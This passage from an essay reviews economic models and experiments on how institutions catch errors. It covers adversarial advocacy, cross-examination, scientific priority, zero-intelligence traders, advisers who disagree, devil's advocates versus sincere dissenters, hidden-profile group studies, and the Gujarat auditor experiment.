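An investigator who only wants the right decision has a weaker version of the same problem. Stephenson points out in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* that thorough research is less attractive to such a person, who knows that the evidence may point both ways and leave the decision roughly where it would have been anyway. Kim (2014) likewise finds in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* that advocates exert more effort.

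The result is fragile in several ways. Beniers and colleagues let the advocates search for evidence in two rounds and found that an early success discourages the other side. If the advocate for A finds evidence in the first round, the advocate for B can no longer win, only restore the status quo. Unless B's advocate is paid for doing that, they stop searching just when the case for A most needs testing. The decision-maker can pay advocates when the status quo holds, and twice as much when they win, but then advocates sometimes get paid for doing nothing.

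It is cheaper for advocates to take turns, because the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward to suit what the first has found. In government budgeting, for example, a spending ministry argues for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut. However, taking turns makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

Stephenson describes a case in which advocacy fails entirely. A legislature will abandon the status quo only if two separate pieces of evidence support the same alternative. One piece isn't enough to win, and neither advocate expects the opponent to supply the other, so neither searches. A single investigator could find both pieces and might well do so. Advocacy suits questions in which each side's evidence counts by itself, but many errors can be shown only by combining evidence. Herndon's case against *Growth in a Time of Debt*, for example,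 depended on several faults taken together.

Moderate opposition can work better than strong opposition. Stephenson considers a government agency whose proposals go to an overseer that can do its own research. If the two want nearly the same thing, the agency can leave the research to the overseer. If they want very different things, the overseer won't trust the agency's research however good it is, so the agency again has little reason to do any. The agency does the most research when their aims differ somewhat, because the overseer will then accept a well-researched proposal to avoid doing the research itself. This argument depends on their differing aims and would hold even if the agency and overseer reasoned identically.

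### When cross-examination replaces investigation

Advocates can also win by discrediting the other side's evidence. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though he added that a lawyer can use it to make truth look like falsehood. Claude Fluet and Thomas Lanzi have modelled how cross-examination affects the search for evidence.

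Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, give the example of a patient who suffers complications and sues for malpractice. The complications may come from careless treatment or from a pre-existing condition. Half of all patients have old medical records that would show whether they had the condition, and a patient whose record shows it does not disclose the record. The defendant's side finds an existing record 70% of the time. Without cross-examination, the patient wins 88% of such cases and the court gets 21% of them wrong.

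Now the defendant's lawyer may question the patient. Questioning always exposes a patient who is hiding a record, but it also makes some patients who have no record look evasive. At first the error rate stays at 21%, though more of the errors now favour the defendant. Then the defendant stops searching for records, since questioning already exposes hidden ones. The court knows this and becomes more suspicious of any patient who produces no record, because nobody else has looked for one. The lawyer can then win with rougher questions, which make 92% of honest patients without records look evasive. In the end the patient wins only 37% of cases, and the court gets 33% of cases wrong.

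In Fluet and Lanzi's later paper, *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (2026), both sides choose how hard to search for evidence. Fluet and Lanzi also consider re-examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions to repair the damage done by cross-examination. In one of their numerical examples, a court would be right 50% of the time if it received no evidence and 85% if it saw all of it. Accuracy under the three procedures falls between these figures.

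| Procedure | Plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence | Defendant's chance of finding it | Honest plaintiffs who fail the questioning | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 86% | 50% | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 84% | 41% | 5% | 77.4% |

The defendant searches less because questioning substitutes for counter-evidence, and the plaintiff searches less because even a good case may now fail. Re-examination rescues most honest plaintiffs and restores some of the searching. But the small net gain depends on the kind of questioning. With a second kind, which more often makes plaintiffs look as if they are hiding something, cross-examination and re-examination together give 76.0%, slightly worse than no questioning.

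These differences are small and come from chosen numbers, and Fluet and Lanzi note that there is little empirical evidence on cross-examination. The direction of the effect still matters for the incentive position. An adversary gains from whatever makes the opponent lose, and exposing real errors is only one way to do that. If attacking the opponent is easier than checking the facts, a stronger incentive to win produces more attacks and less checking.

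### Who judges, and who pays

Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz divide adversarial justice into two stages. The parties first provide information, and the court then decides. They say much of the economic literature concentrates on the first stage. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, for example, the decision-maker always recognises evidence and never mistakes anything else for it.

It is easy to see what happens without that assumption. Return to the two advocates who each have a 50% chance of finding evidence, but suppose that one who finds nothing can present a plausible, worthless argument, which the judge accepts with probability f. An advocate who searches now appears to have a case with probability 0.5 + 0.5f, and one who doesn't search with probability f. The opponent searches too, and fails to make an apparent case with probability 0.5(1 − f). The gain from searching is the difference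 between the first two probabilities multiplied by the third:

0.25(1 − f)²

This is the original 25 points with a judge who is never fooled, but about 6 points with one who accepts half of all worthless arguments. A gullible judge therefore decides some cases wrongly and also causes the advocates to lose much of their reason to look for evidence. Proposals to have AI systems debate before a human judge face the same problem.

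The judge can also have a blind spot. If an advocate raises a sound objection that conflicts with an assumption the judge takes for granted, the judge may dismiss it. Advocates therefore gain only from pointing out errors the judge can recognize, and those who expect this won't look for other errors, even ones they could see.

Partisans have one advantage over a neutral investigator when the judge is biased or corrupt. In Iossa and Palumbo's model, a judge may secretly favour the wrong decision, and the losing party can appeal at its own expense. Each party knows that its opponent hides damaging evidence, so the loser has more reason to suspect that proof of a wrong decision exists and to look for it. Iossa and Palumbo conclude that partisans should supply the evidence where judges have wide discretion, and that an impartial investigator should supply it where fixed rules bind judges. They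 see this pattern in common-law countries such as the United States, which combine active parties with freer judges, and in the civil-law countries of continental Europe, which combine official investigation with stricter codes.

Incentives also cost money, and in a lawsuit most of the money goes towards winning a larger share of a fixed prize. If both sides double their spending on equally good lawyers, their chances of winning may not change. In Parisi's model, both litigants spend less when the judge's own findings carry more weight, as they do in a more inquisitorial procedure. Parisi finds that a more adversarial procedure is worthwhile for cases of wide social importance, and a more inquisitorial one where litigation is expensive for the parties or the court is good at finding evidence itself.

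Unequal wealth is a more serious problem for error correction. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But a defendant's spending on investigation depends mainly on personal wealth, whereas the state controls the whole budget of an inquisitorial system. In the damages example, the judge reached the right figure because each party had the whole file. If a defendant can't afford to look for the £25,000 document, the judge is as badly informed as if there had been no opponent.

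### Credit for being first

Science has no judge of this kind and no assigned sides, but by convention the first scientist to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher argued that ambition for this credit can lead a community to spread its efforts better than a pure concern for the truth would.

Suppose ten scientists are working on the same problem and agree about everything relevant to it. Method A has a 60% chance of being workable and method B a 30% chance. If a method is workable, each scientist who uses it has a 30% chance of solving the problem. If each scientist chooses the method most likely to work, all ten will choose A, and the community's chance of success will be 58.3%. The tenth scientist adds almost nothing to that chance by working on A, and would add about five times as much by working on B instead.

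Now suppose the scientists care about credit. When a method succeeds, one of its users gets the credit, and each user is equally likely to get it.

| Scientists on A and B | Chance that the community succeeds | Each A user's chance of credit | Each B user's chance of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58.3% | 5.8% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 61.4% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 63.2% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 7 and 3 | 63.9% | 7.9% | 6.6% |

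When all ten scientists work on A, one who moves to B raises their chance of credit from 5.8% to 9.0%. A second who follows goes from 6.4% to 7.7%. A third would drop from 7.1% to 6.6%, so the movement stops with eight on A and two on B. This is close to the best possible split of seven and three, and nobody had to organise it. The two scientists on B agree with their colleagues that A is twice as promising, but they chose B because it was less crowded.

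In the table, both methods receive credit if both succeed, but under the real convention only the first success counts. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defended this strictness, arguing that a second discovery of the same thing brings society little extra benefit, so scientists should go where they are most likely to add a first one. In the example, if the two methods are equally fast, a strict rule makes B less attractive, because its users will often find that A has already succeeded. Only one scientist then stays on B, and the community's chance of success is 61.4%. This is still better than 58.3%, but it shows that the details of the reward matter.

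Kitcher's argument complicates the dispute between cognitive diversity and incentives, because in it rewards produce variety in methods. Ten people who think alike end up searching in two different ways, which is much of what Hong and Page wanted from a diverse team. But all ten already knew about method B. Credit can spread people across the methods they have thought of, and it may give someone a reason to invent a third, but no one can switch to a method that nobody has thought of.

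The priority rule also hinders some error correction, because it offers little reward for second successes such as replications. A scientist who spends months repeating a colleague's study earns hardly any credit for confirming it, and nobody knows beforehand which studies will fail. Overturning a famous result counts as a first, so checkers who want credit will concentrate on famous results that they already suspect. On Hull's account, scientists also check the results they build on, so some less famous or less suspect results get checked too. Even so, three years passed before anyone published a correction of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, and the person who eventually corrected it started with a class assignment.

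### Traders who bid at random

A fourth argument doesn't depend on clever people. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a market in which the traders were simple programs that made random offers. Each buyer had a value for the goods and each seller had a cost. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices and a deal happens as soon as a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. The programs remembered nothing, learned nothing and didn't try to make a profit. Gode and Sunder imposed one rule on them, that no buyer could bid above its value and no seller could ask for less than its cost.

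These random traders captured nearly 99% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders in the same market. When Gode and Sunder removed the rule against losses, the random traders captured less, and in some markets much less.

If a buyer values an item at £100 and a seller can supply it for £60, any deal between them must be at a price between £60 and £100, so both gain. A buyer who values the item at £50 can never close a deal with that seller, whatever random numbers come up. Buyers with high values can bid more, so they are more likely to trade, as are sellers with low costs. The rules block harmful deals and favour valuable ones, and no trader has to understand what is going on.

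This supports procedure and not incentives, because the random traders don't respond to rewards. Hull's scientists and Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates do good work because they are rewarded for it, whereas Gode and Sunder's traders produce a good result because the rules exclude most of the bad ones. An organisation could apply the same approach to errors by refusing to release any work that fails a fixed test, regardless of who did it or why. The test would catch only errors that somebody had thought to test for.

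Trading efficiently is also different from discovering errors. In the simulation, every buyer's value is correct by definition, so there are no mistakes to find. If the item were a company's shares and all the buyers overestimated its future profits, the same rules would smoothly transfer the shares to the buyers who overestimated them most. In a real market, traders can correct such a price by betting against it, and the possible profit gives them a strong incentive to do so, but only if they already think the price may be wrong.

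## The case that real disagreement supplies the incentive

Defenders of the disagreement position believe that most error correction works like betting against a share price, which appeals only to people who think the price is wrong. People who think they see a mistake want others to see it too, so they look for proof. On this view, disagreement is itself an incentive, so it makes little sense to ask whether the disagreement or the incentive led to the correction.

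The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this view in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that students learn too little from hearing objections from their own teachers, because the teachers supply a refutation with each one. Students need to hear objections from "persons who actually believe them" and who will defend them as well as they can. Mill also thought that teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post" when they have no enemy to face. The followers of a new creed know what it means and why they hold it, because they constantly have to defend it. Once it has won or stopped spreading, they keep repeating the words but forget the reasons for them.

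Mill made an exception for mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side". He was thinking of students learning correct proofs. But disagreement can also help to expose a simple mistake that nobody would defend, as it may have done with the one in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet.

Mill wanted people to imagine opponents where none existed and give them the best case that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". He admired Socrates' questioning and the formal disputations of the Middle Ages as ways of doing this. So he regarded assigned dissent as a useful but inferior substitute for genuine dissent.

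### Why people check other people's arguments harder

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, offer an evolutionary explanation of why opponents are useful. People depend on what others tell them, but speakers can gain by misleading their listeners. Listeners protect themselves by judging how far to trust the speaker and by comparing each new claim with what they already believe. A speaker who meets doubt can respond with arguments, which the listener can then evaluate. Mercier and Sperber conclude that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments, not to improve the beliefs of someone thinking alone.

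This would explain why people who reason about their own opinions mostly find support for them, since someone trying to persuade an audience has little use for reasons against their own view. It would also explain why people do badly on abstract logic problems in the laboratory but, according to Mercier and Sperber, argue skilfully when the same problems come up in a debate.

If they are right, trying harder to check one's own work won't solve the problem, because the extra effort goes into finding more support for it. A colleague who already agrees is not much better, because people don't question claims that fit their beliefs, and so both will be lenient towards the same mistakes. Two people who disagree each build their own case and look for flaws in the other's, so together they examine both sides even though neither is trying to be fair.

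But disagreement ensures only that a claim is examined closely. Mercier and Sperber point out that a listener who notices a conflict with earlier beliefs can revise those beliefs or reject the claim, and rejecting it is easier. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but thinks that people then came to use it for reflection and for weighing consequences. On Evans's view, a careful person can sometimes catch a mistake without an opponent, though an opponent helps. The practical point still holds, because it requires only that people are more lenient towards their own arguments than towards other people's, whatever the evolutionary reason.

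### An adviser who wants to change your mind

Mercier and Sperber's listeners examine claims that reach them, but correcting an error often also requires someone to find evidence. Che and Kartik (2009) built a model in *Opinions as Incentives* to test whether disagreement alone can make a person do this.

In the model, a decision-maker relies on an adviser for evidence. The adviser shares the decision-maker's goals, has the same ability and costs as any other adviser, and differs only in prior belief. The adviser therefore brings none of the new methods that help Hong and Page's diverse teams. The decision-maker also can't pay for effort or evidence, so the adviser has none of the rewards that motivate Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates.

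Suppose a manager has to decide how many delivery vans to buy. She thinks the right number is about 100, and her adviser thinks it is about 120. Both want to get it right, and both know that they disagree. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 20 vans, and the loss from a mistake is the square of its size. The adviser can put effort into running a trial, which may produce a result. The result would be imprecise, and both would give it the same weight as their own prior estimate.

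Without a trial result, the manager buys 100 vans, which the adviser considers 20 too few. He expects a trial to point to about 120. The manager would then average that with her own estimate and buy 110. So he expects the trial to halve her mistake, from 20 vans to 10, and cut its cost from 400 to 100. The manager expects a trial to point to 100 and bring him closer to her view. They can't both be right, but his motive for wanting a trial depends only on what he expects.

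In general, if μ is the difference between the two estimates and ρ is the weight that both people give to the evidence (here one half), the adviser values the chance to persuade at

μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

The first term is the loss from their disagreement without evidence, and the second is the loss from the disagreement that remains after they have evidence. An adviser who agrees with the manager also gains from a trial, because better information leads to a better decision. In this example that gain is 200 whatever the adviser believes. The table's figures apply when the manager sees the trial's results.

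| Difference of opinion | Gain from better information | Gain from persuasion | Total gain from a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 vans | 200 | 75 | 275 |
| 20 vans | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 40 vans | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

An adviser who disagrees by 20 vans has two and a half times as much reason to run the trial as one who agrees. He reasons the same way as the other adviser, and nobody has offered him a reward.

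Now suppose the adviser sees the result first. He can't forge one, but he can hide it and say the trial produced nothing. If half of all trials produce a result, he will hide any result that points to between about 54 and 94 vans. He reveals higher figures because they help his case more than silence does, and lower ones because the evidence is so strong that even he wants a much smaller fleet. The manager knows this, so when he reports nothing she suspects he is hiding a low figure and buys 97 vans instead of 100. Her suspicion gives him a second reason to search, because he can avoid it only by showing her a result. Che and Kartik call this motive avoiding prejudice. With it, his gain from finding a result rises from 500 to more than 620.

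The manager therefore faces a trade-off, because an adviser who disagrees with her more will search harder but also hide more. If every adviser made the same effort, she would do best with one who agreed with her completely.

### Why a little disagreement is better than none

Che and Kartik proved that when effort does vary, the manager is always better off with some small difference of opinion than with none. As the difference shrinks, the harm shrinks faster than the benefit. Halving a small difference cuts the gain from persuasion to a quarter, since that gain depends on the square of the difference. It cuts the loss from hidden results to about an eighth, because the adviser hides a range half as wide and each hidden result does about a quarter of the damage. So when the difference is small enough, the benefit of the extra effort must exceed the harm from hiding.

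A small difference in preferences carries no such guarantee. Imagine another adviser who agrees that 100 is the best estimate but wants 20 vans more than the right number, perhaps because he will run the fleet. The manager buys 100 if she sees no result and the number the result suggests if she sees one, and either way he wants 20 more. He doesn't expect the evidence to favour him, so the chance to persuade her gives him no reason to look for it. Avoiding her suspicion still gives him a reason, but when the difference is small, this benefit is about the same size as the harm from his hiding results. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, a biased adviser is worse than an unbiased one until the bias reaches about twice the standard deviation of the manager's own uncertainty.

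Belief and preference also reinforce each other. An adviser who wants 10 extra vans and believes the evidence will favour a larger fleet gains 700 from a visible result. If he wants the extra vans but expects the evidence to favour a fleet 20 smaller than the manager's estimate, he gains only 300. Che and Kartik call the first adviser a zealot and the second a skeptic. An advocate paid to argue a case he privately thinks is weak resembles the skeptic.

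Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates seem to contradict this, because they search for evidence without holding any belief about their cause. This is partly because the decisions differ. The manager can choose any number of vans, so new evidence may move the choice further from what an adviser wants. When a decision has only two possible outcomes and is already going against someone, new evidence can't hurt that person and might help. Che and Kartik note that other economists have found this in models of juries. So preference alone may be enough to motivate the losing side in a trial, while people who believe what they argue have more of an advantage when a question has many possible answers.

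The adviser's motive also depends on the manager keeping the final decision. If she lets him decide, he will buy 120 vans without running a trial, and a result will be worth only 200 to him. Critics may therefore stop looking for evidence if an organisation puts them in charge.

Taken literally, the version with visible results implies that the manager should choose the most extreme adviser she can find. Che and Kartik don't recommend that, because real decision-makers tend to dismiss evidence that is far from what they expect, or take it as a sign that the adviser is incompetent. Extreme advisers can foresee this, so they will search less.

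Che and Kartik offer little evidence from real institutions. In a simple regression, they found that US Supreme Court majority opinions tend to be longer when more judges dissent, and they interpret the extra length as a sign of greater effort to persuade. But length is a poor measure of effort, and difficult cases could produce both long opinions and dissent.

Disagreement also has limits in the model. The manager and the adviser disagree about the number of vans but agree on what any trial result would mean, so a trial that measured the wrong thing would mislead them both. In the earlier formula, their disagreement does not change the shared blind spot. It changes d, the chance that a checker finds and reports any other error. It raises d because the adviser finds more evidence, but also lowers it because he conceals any evidence that would show he is wrong.

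### Believers and actors

If disagreement works because people believe what they argue, a devil's advocate should be a weak replacement for a sincere dissenter. The Catholic Church created the office in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and ended it in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called her a fraud and believed it. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), suspects, though nobody can check, that Hitchens's testimony still led to better scrutiny.

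Nemeth and her students at Berkeley set out to measure the difference. In their first experiment, begun in 1998, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury claim by computer. Everyone favoured low compensation, below $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were all written by the experimenters. In some groups everybody agreed. In others one person argued for high compensation, using exactly the same words whether the opinion was presented as sincere or the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

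Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original opinion. The devil's advocate seems to have made them more comfortable with that opinion.

The participants may have doubted what the advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate during an eight-round discussion of a management problem. The group did not know the first advocate's real opinion, but knew that the second disagreed with the assigned argument and that the third agreed with it. All four followed the same script. Afterwards the participants suggested as many solutions as they could. Only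 the sincere dissenter led them to produce more and better solutions, and even the advocate known to agree with the argument made no significant difference.

This last comparison is awkward for the disagreement position as well as for devil's advocates. The third advocate really did disagree with the group, and everyone knew it. If genuine disagreement were enough, that advocate should have done as well as the sincere dissenter, who differed only in that nobody had asked her to speak. Nemeth suggests that people respond to the courage of someone who volunteers an unpopular opinion, and that they see no point in arguing with a person who is playing a part. As she told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". This explanation fits the first two advocates better than the third, who sincerely held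 the opinion but had been asked to argue for it.

The result also counts against Che and Kartik's suggestion that a devil's advocate would work as long as the group didn't know the advocate's real view. They reasoned that the others would then have to take the opposing opinion seriously and try to persuade the advocate. In Nemeth's experiment, that kind of advocate did no better than other devil's advocates. The test isn't exact, since Nemeth and colleagues counted solutions and did not measure how hard people tried to persuade the advocate.

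A more general limit of Nemeth's experiments is that having more ideas or more balanced thoughts isn't the same as correcting an error. The participants also worked alone at computers and read prepared messages, which may not resemble a real argument.

For *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then looked at whether the groups sought information that supported the option they favoured. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence explained much of the effect, which fits Mill's claim that people stop thinking about a question once it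 seems settled.

### Groups that already held the answer

The most informative experiment used a hidden profile, a task with a correct answer that no member of the group could work out alone. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked students in Munich to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. In a pretest, 87% of students who saw all forty points chose C.

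In the main experiment, most groups of three received this information in pieces. Every member saw all four good points of each weaker candidate but only two of the six bad ones. They also saw all three of C's bad points but only three of C's seven good points, so C looked worse than the others. In another pretest, only 11% of students who saw one of these partial profiles chose C. Members of these groups had to combine their information to find that C was the best candidate.

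The researchers asked each person for a preference and then formed groups according to the answers. They discarded 14 groups because of faulty videotapes, which left 135.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |
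| Everyone had seen all the information | 19 | 100% |

Having one member who preferred C helped a great deal, although that person didn't have enough information to prove C was right. The second row matters more for the dispute because those groups contained nobody who was right, yet they still found the right answer more often than groups that agreed. Nemeth had long argued that a dissenter is useful even when mistaken, and here dissent improved decisions, not just the number of ideas.

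The experiment also separates disagreement from differences in knowledge. In every group with partial information, including those that agreed, the three members held different pieces, and together they had everything they needed. The groups that agreed mostly didn't use that information. They talked for 15 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes in the groups that disagreed, and mentioned 54% of the available information, compared with 71%. In one of them, the members said which candidate they preferred, found that they agreed, and stopped without exchanging any information. Four of the 28 never mentioned any facts about C.

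The reward was also the same for every group: members entered a draw for music vouchers if their group chose correctly. Disagreement made people work harder for the same prize, although the prize was small and a larger one might have made the groups that agreed talk for longer.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that the additional discussion largely explained the better decisions. Groups that disagreed discussed more of the information about every candidate, including C, whom nobody had favoured. They were also a little less likely to keep repeating facts that suited their own preferences or that everyone already knew. Reducing this bias may be necessary too, because in several earlier experiments groups that only talked more didn't make better decisions.

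The amount of disagreement hardly mattered. Groups with one dissenter chose correctly 44% of the time, and groups in which all three members preferred different candidates did so 43% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect if disagreement works by starting a discussion, since one objector can do that.

But the central result is fragile. The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and wouldn't have been if one fewer of the groups that disagreed had found the answer. The researchers also couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random, because they had to build the groups from people's existing preferences. This matters most for the third row, because students who preferred C on partial information may have been better judges of pilots, or more stubborn.

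An earlier experiment, the 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus that began research on hidden profiles, had found no benefit from disagreement. They expected conflict to help their groups of four, but groups whose information should have divided them found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information should have led them to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer two explanations. Stasser and Titus created two equal factions, which may argue differently from a group with a lone dissenter. They also tried to create disagreement by handing out different information, without checking that people then disagreed as planned. By a later calculation, the actual preferences matched the plan in at most 15 of 57 groups. This serious flaw makes the 1985 result weak evidence either for or against a benefit from disagreement.

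A second experiment by some of the Munich researchers, from 2002, is harder to set aside. Groups with a single dissenter found the best option only 5% of the time, and groups that agreed never found it. Groups whose three members all disagreed succeeded 50% of the time, but there were only three options, so one member always favoured the right one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the best option was less clearly superior in that task, so a group had to exchange more information to recognise it. The claim that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong therefore rests mainly on the 2006 experiment.

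### What devil's advocates do achieve

Other research is more favourable to assigned dissent. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk which found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise more than twenty years of studies as showing that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan, work better than expert advice given without any conflict. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that even on a hidden profile, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal friction. According to the same study, the advantage may shrink when the right answer is harder to uncover.

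Most of these findings don't conflict with the case for genuine dissent. The reviews compare a devil's advocate with no opposition, while the experiment with 201 employees and managers compares one with a real opponent. Assigned dissent can be better than none and still be weaker than genuine dissent. Only Nemeth's finding that her advocates made no significant difference clashes with the reviews, and her use of a script may explain why. A devil's advocate who has to think up objections gives the group new information, and the procedure also makes people discuss a proposal in an orderly way. Nemeth kept the arguments identical to isolate the effect of sincerity, so her experiments exclude any benefit from an advocate's own research.

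Authentic and contrived dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to put more money into a failing choice. Groups of three divided money between two options over several rounds. Some groups disagreed at the start and others didn't, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups that disagreed and used a devil's advocate became less likely to keep backing the losing option.

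One possible reason is that people with doubts often keep quiet, and a formal role makes it acceptable to voice them. A devil's advocate in a group that agrees has few real doubts to express. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Nemeth's third advocate, who believed the assigned argument and still had no effect. Perhaps assigning the role makes the argument less persuasive when one person is the only source of opposition, but matters less when the group was already divided.

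### The role or the missing reward

A defender of incentives can accept nearly all of these results. Unlike Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, a typical devil's advocate earns nothing by winning and loses nothing by arguing badly, so the incentive position also predicts a weak performance. The experiments compare people who believe an argument with people who are playing a role, but they don't test whether role-players argue better when they gain by winning.

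Nemeth's dissenters all used the same script, so no reward could have improved their arguments, and the devil's advocate's weak effect must have come from how listeners reacted. People discount an opponent who has been told to oppose them, but this might depend on the stakes. Nemeth's participants lost nothing by ignoring the devil's advocate, whereas a litigant who ignores the opposing lawyer may lose the case, even though hardly anyone in a courtroom assumes that the lawyer believes every word.

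An example Nemeth recommends suggests that effort and accountability can partly make up for the missing belief. After staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital decide to buy a share, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and the writer has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this assigned dissent about as close to real dissent as an organisation can get without an actual dissenter. She is more doubtful about red teams, which compete to defeat each other's plans, because they also lack sincerity. Both judgements are her opinion, and she gives no figures on whether the memos improve the firm's investments.

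The best evidence for genuine disagreement doesn't isolate the effect of belief either. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues required each group to reach a unanimous decision, so anyone who disagreed could hold up the other two until they offered better reasons. Members of a group that already agreed had nobody to convince. Under majority rule, two people who preferred the same candidate could have outvoted the third at once, and the group might never have had the extra discussion. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the unanimity rule, which made dissent hard to ignore. Even the power to block a decision often isn't enough to change the outcome. Nemeth told Schlitz that in real juries the majority on the first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time.

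A direct test would use the same hidden profile with a devil's advocate who prepares the arguments independently and receives a substantial payment if the group abandons a wrong choice. If these groups did as well as groups with an unpaid dissenter who believes the arguments, the missing reward would explain why the usual devil's advocate is less effective. If listeners still dismissed the paid advocate when the arguments were just as good, the dissenter's belief would have an effect that payment can't reproduce.

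## What happens when the incentives change and the people do not

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator let a team of economists change this arrangement for a random half of the eligible plants in two regions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the change cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although many of the same audit firms worked under both arrangements.

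### The Gujarat audit experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and put 233 of them under new rules for two years. These plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, which was enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

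Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors didn't expect it. The results were clearest for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in the band. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced that figure by 23 percentage points. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

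In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. This mattered because the better-paid scheme might have attracted better auditors. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. A stricter measure, the gap between the auditor's figure and the college's figure for the same plant, also narrowed within firms, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

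The reforms came as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each part. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the bonus began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Some parts would probably fail alone. A fixed fee, for example, does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor.

The auditors' errors were false reports and had nothing to do with blind spots. Before the experiment, a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price many auditors can't have taken all the readings, and others presumably took them and changed the numbers. The colleges that exposed them used the same technology and standard procedures, and didn't need an unusual way of thinking. The reform raised d in the earlier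 formula, but it didn't test whether incentives can reduce the shared blind spot, s.

### When people know and keep quiet

Corporate fraud is a good subject for studying why employees stay silent, because few frauds can happen without several of them knowing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Excluding frauds that the companies disclosed themselves, employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, and regulators from outside finance, such as those for energy or aviation, another 13%. Auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to police such companies, exposed 7%.

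This spread is weak evidence for cognitive diversity because the people concerned differed mainly in what they had access to. An employee may learn of a fraud during ordinary work, whereas an outside investor has to search for it. Differences in access matter for error correction even when everyone reasons the same way.

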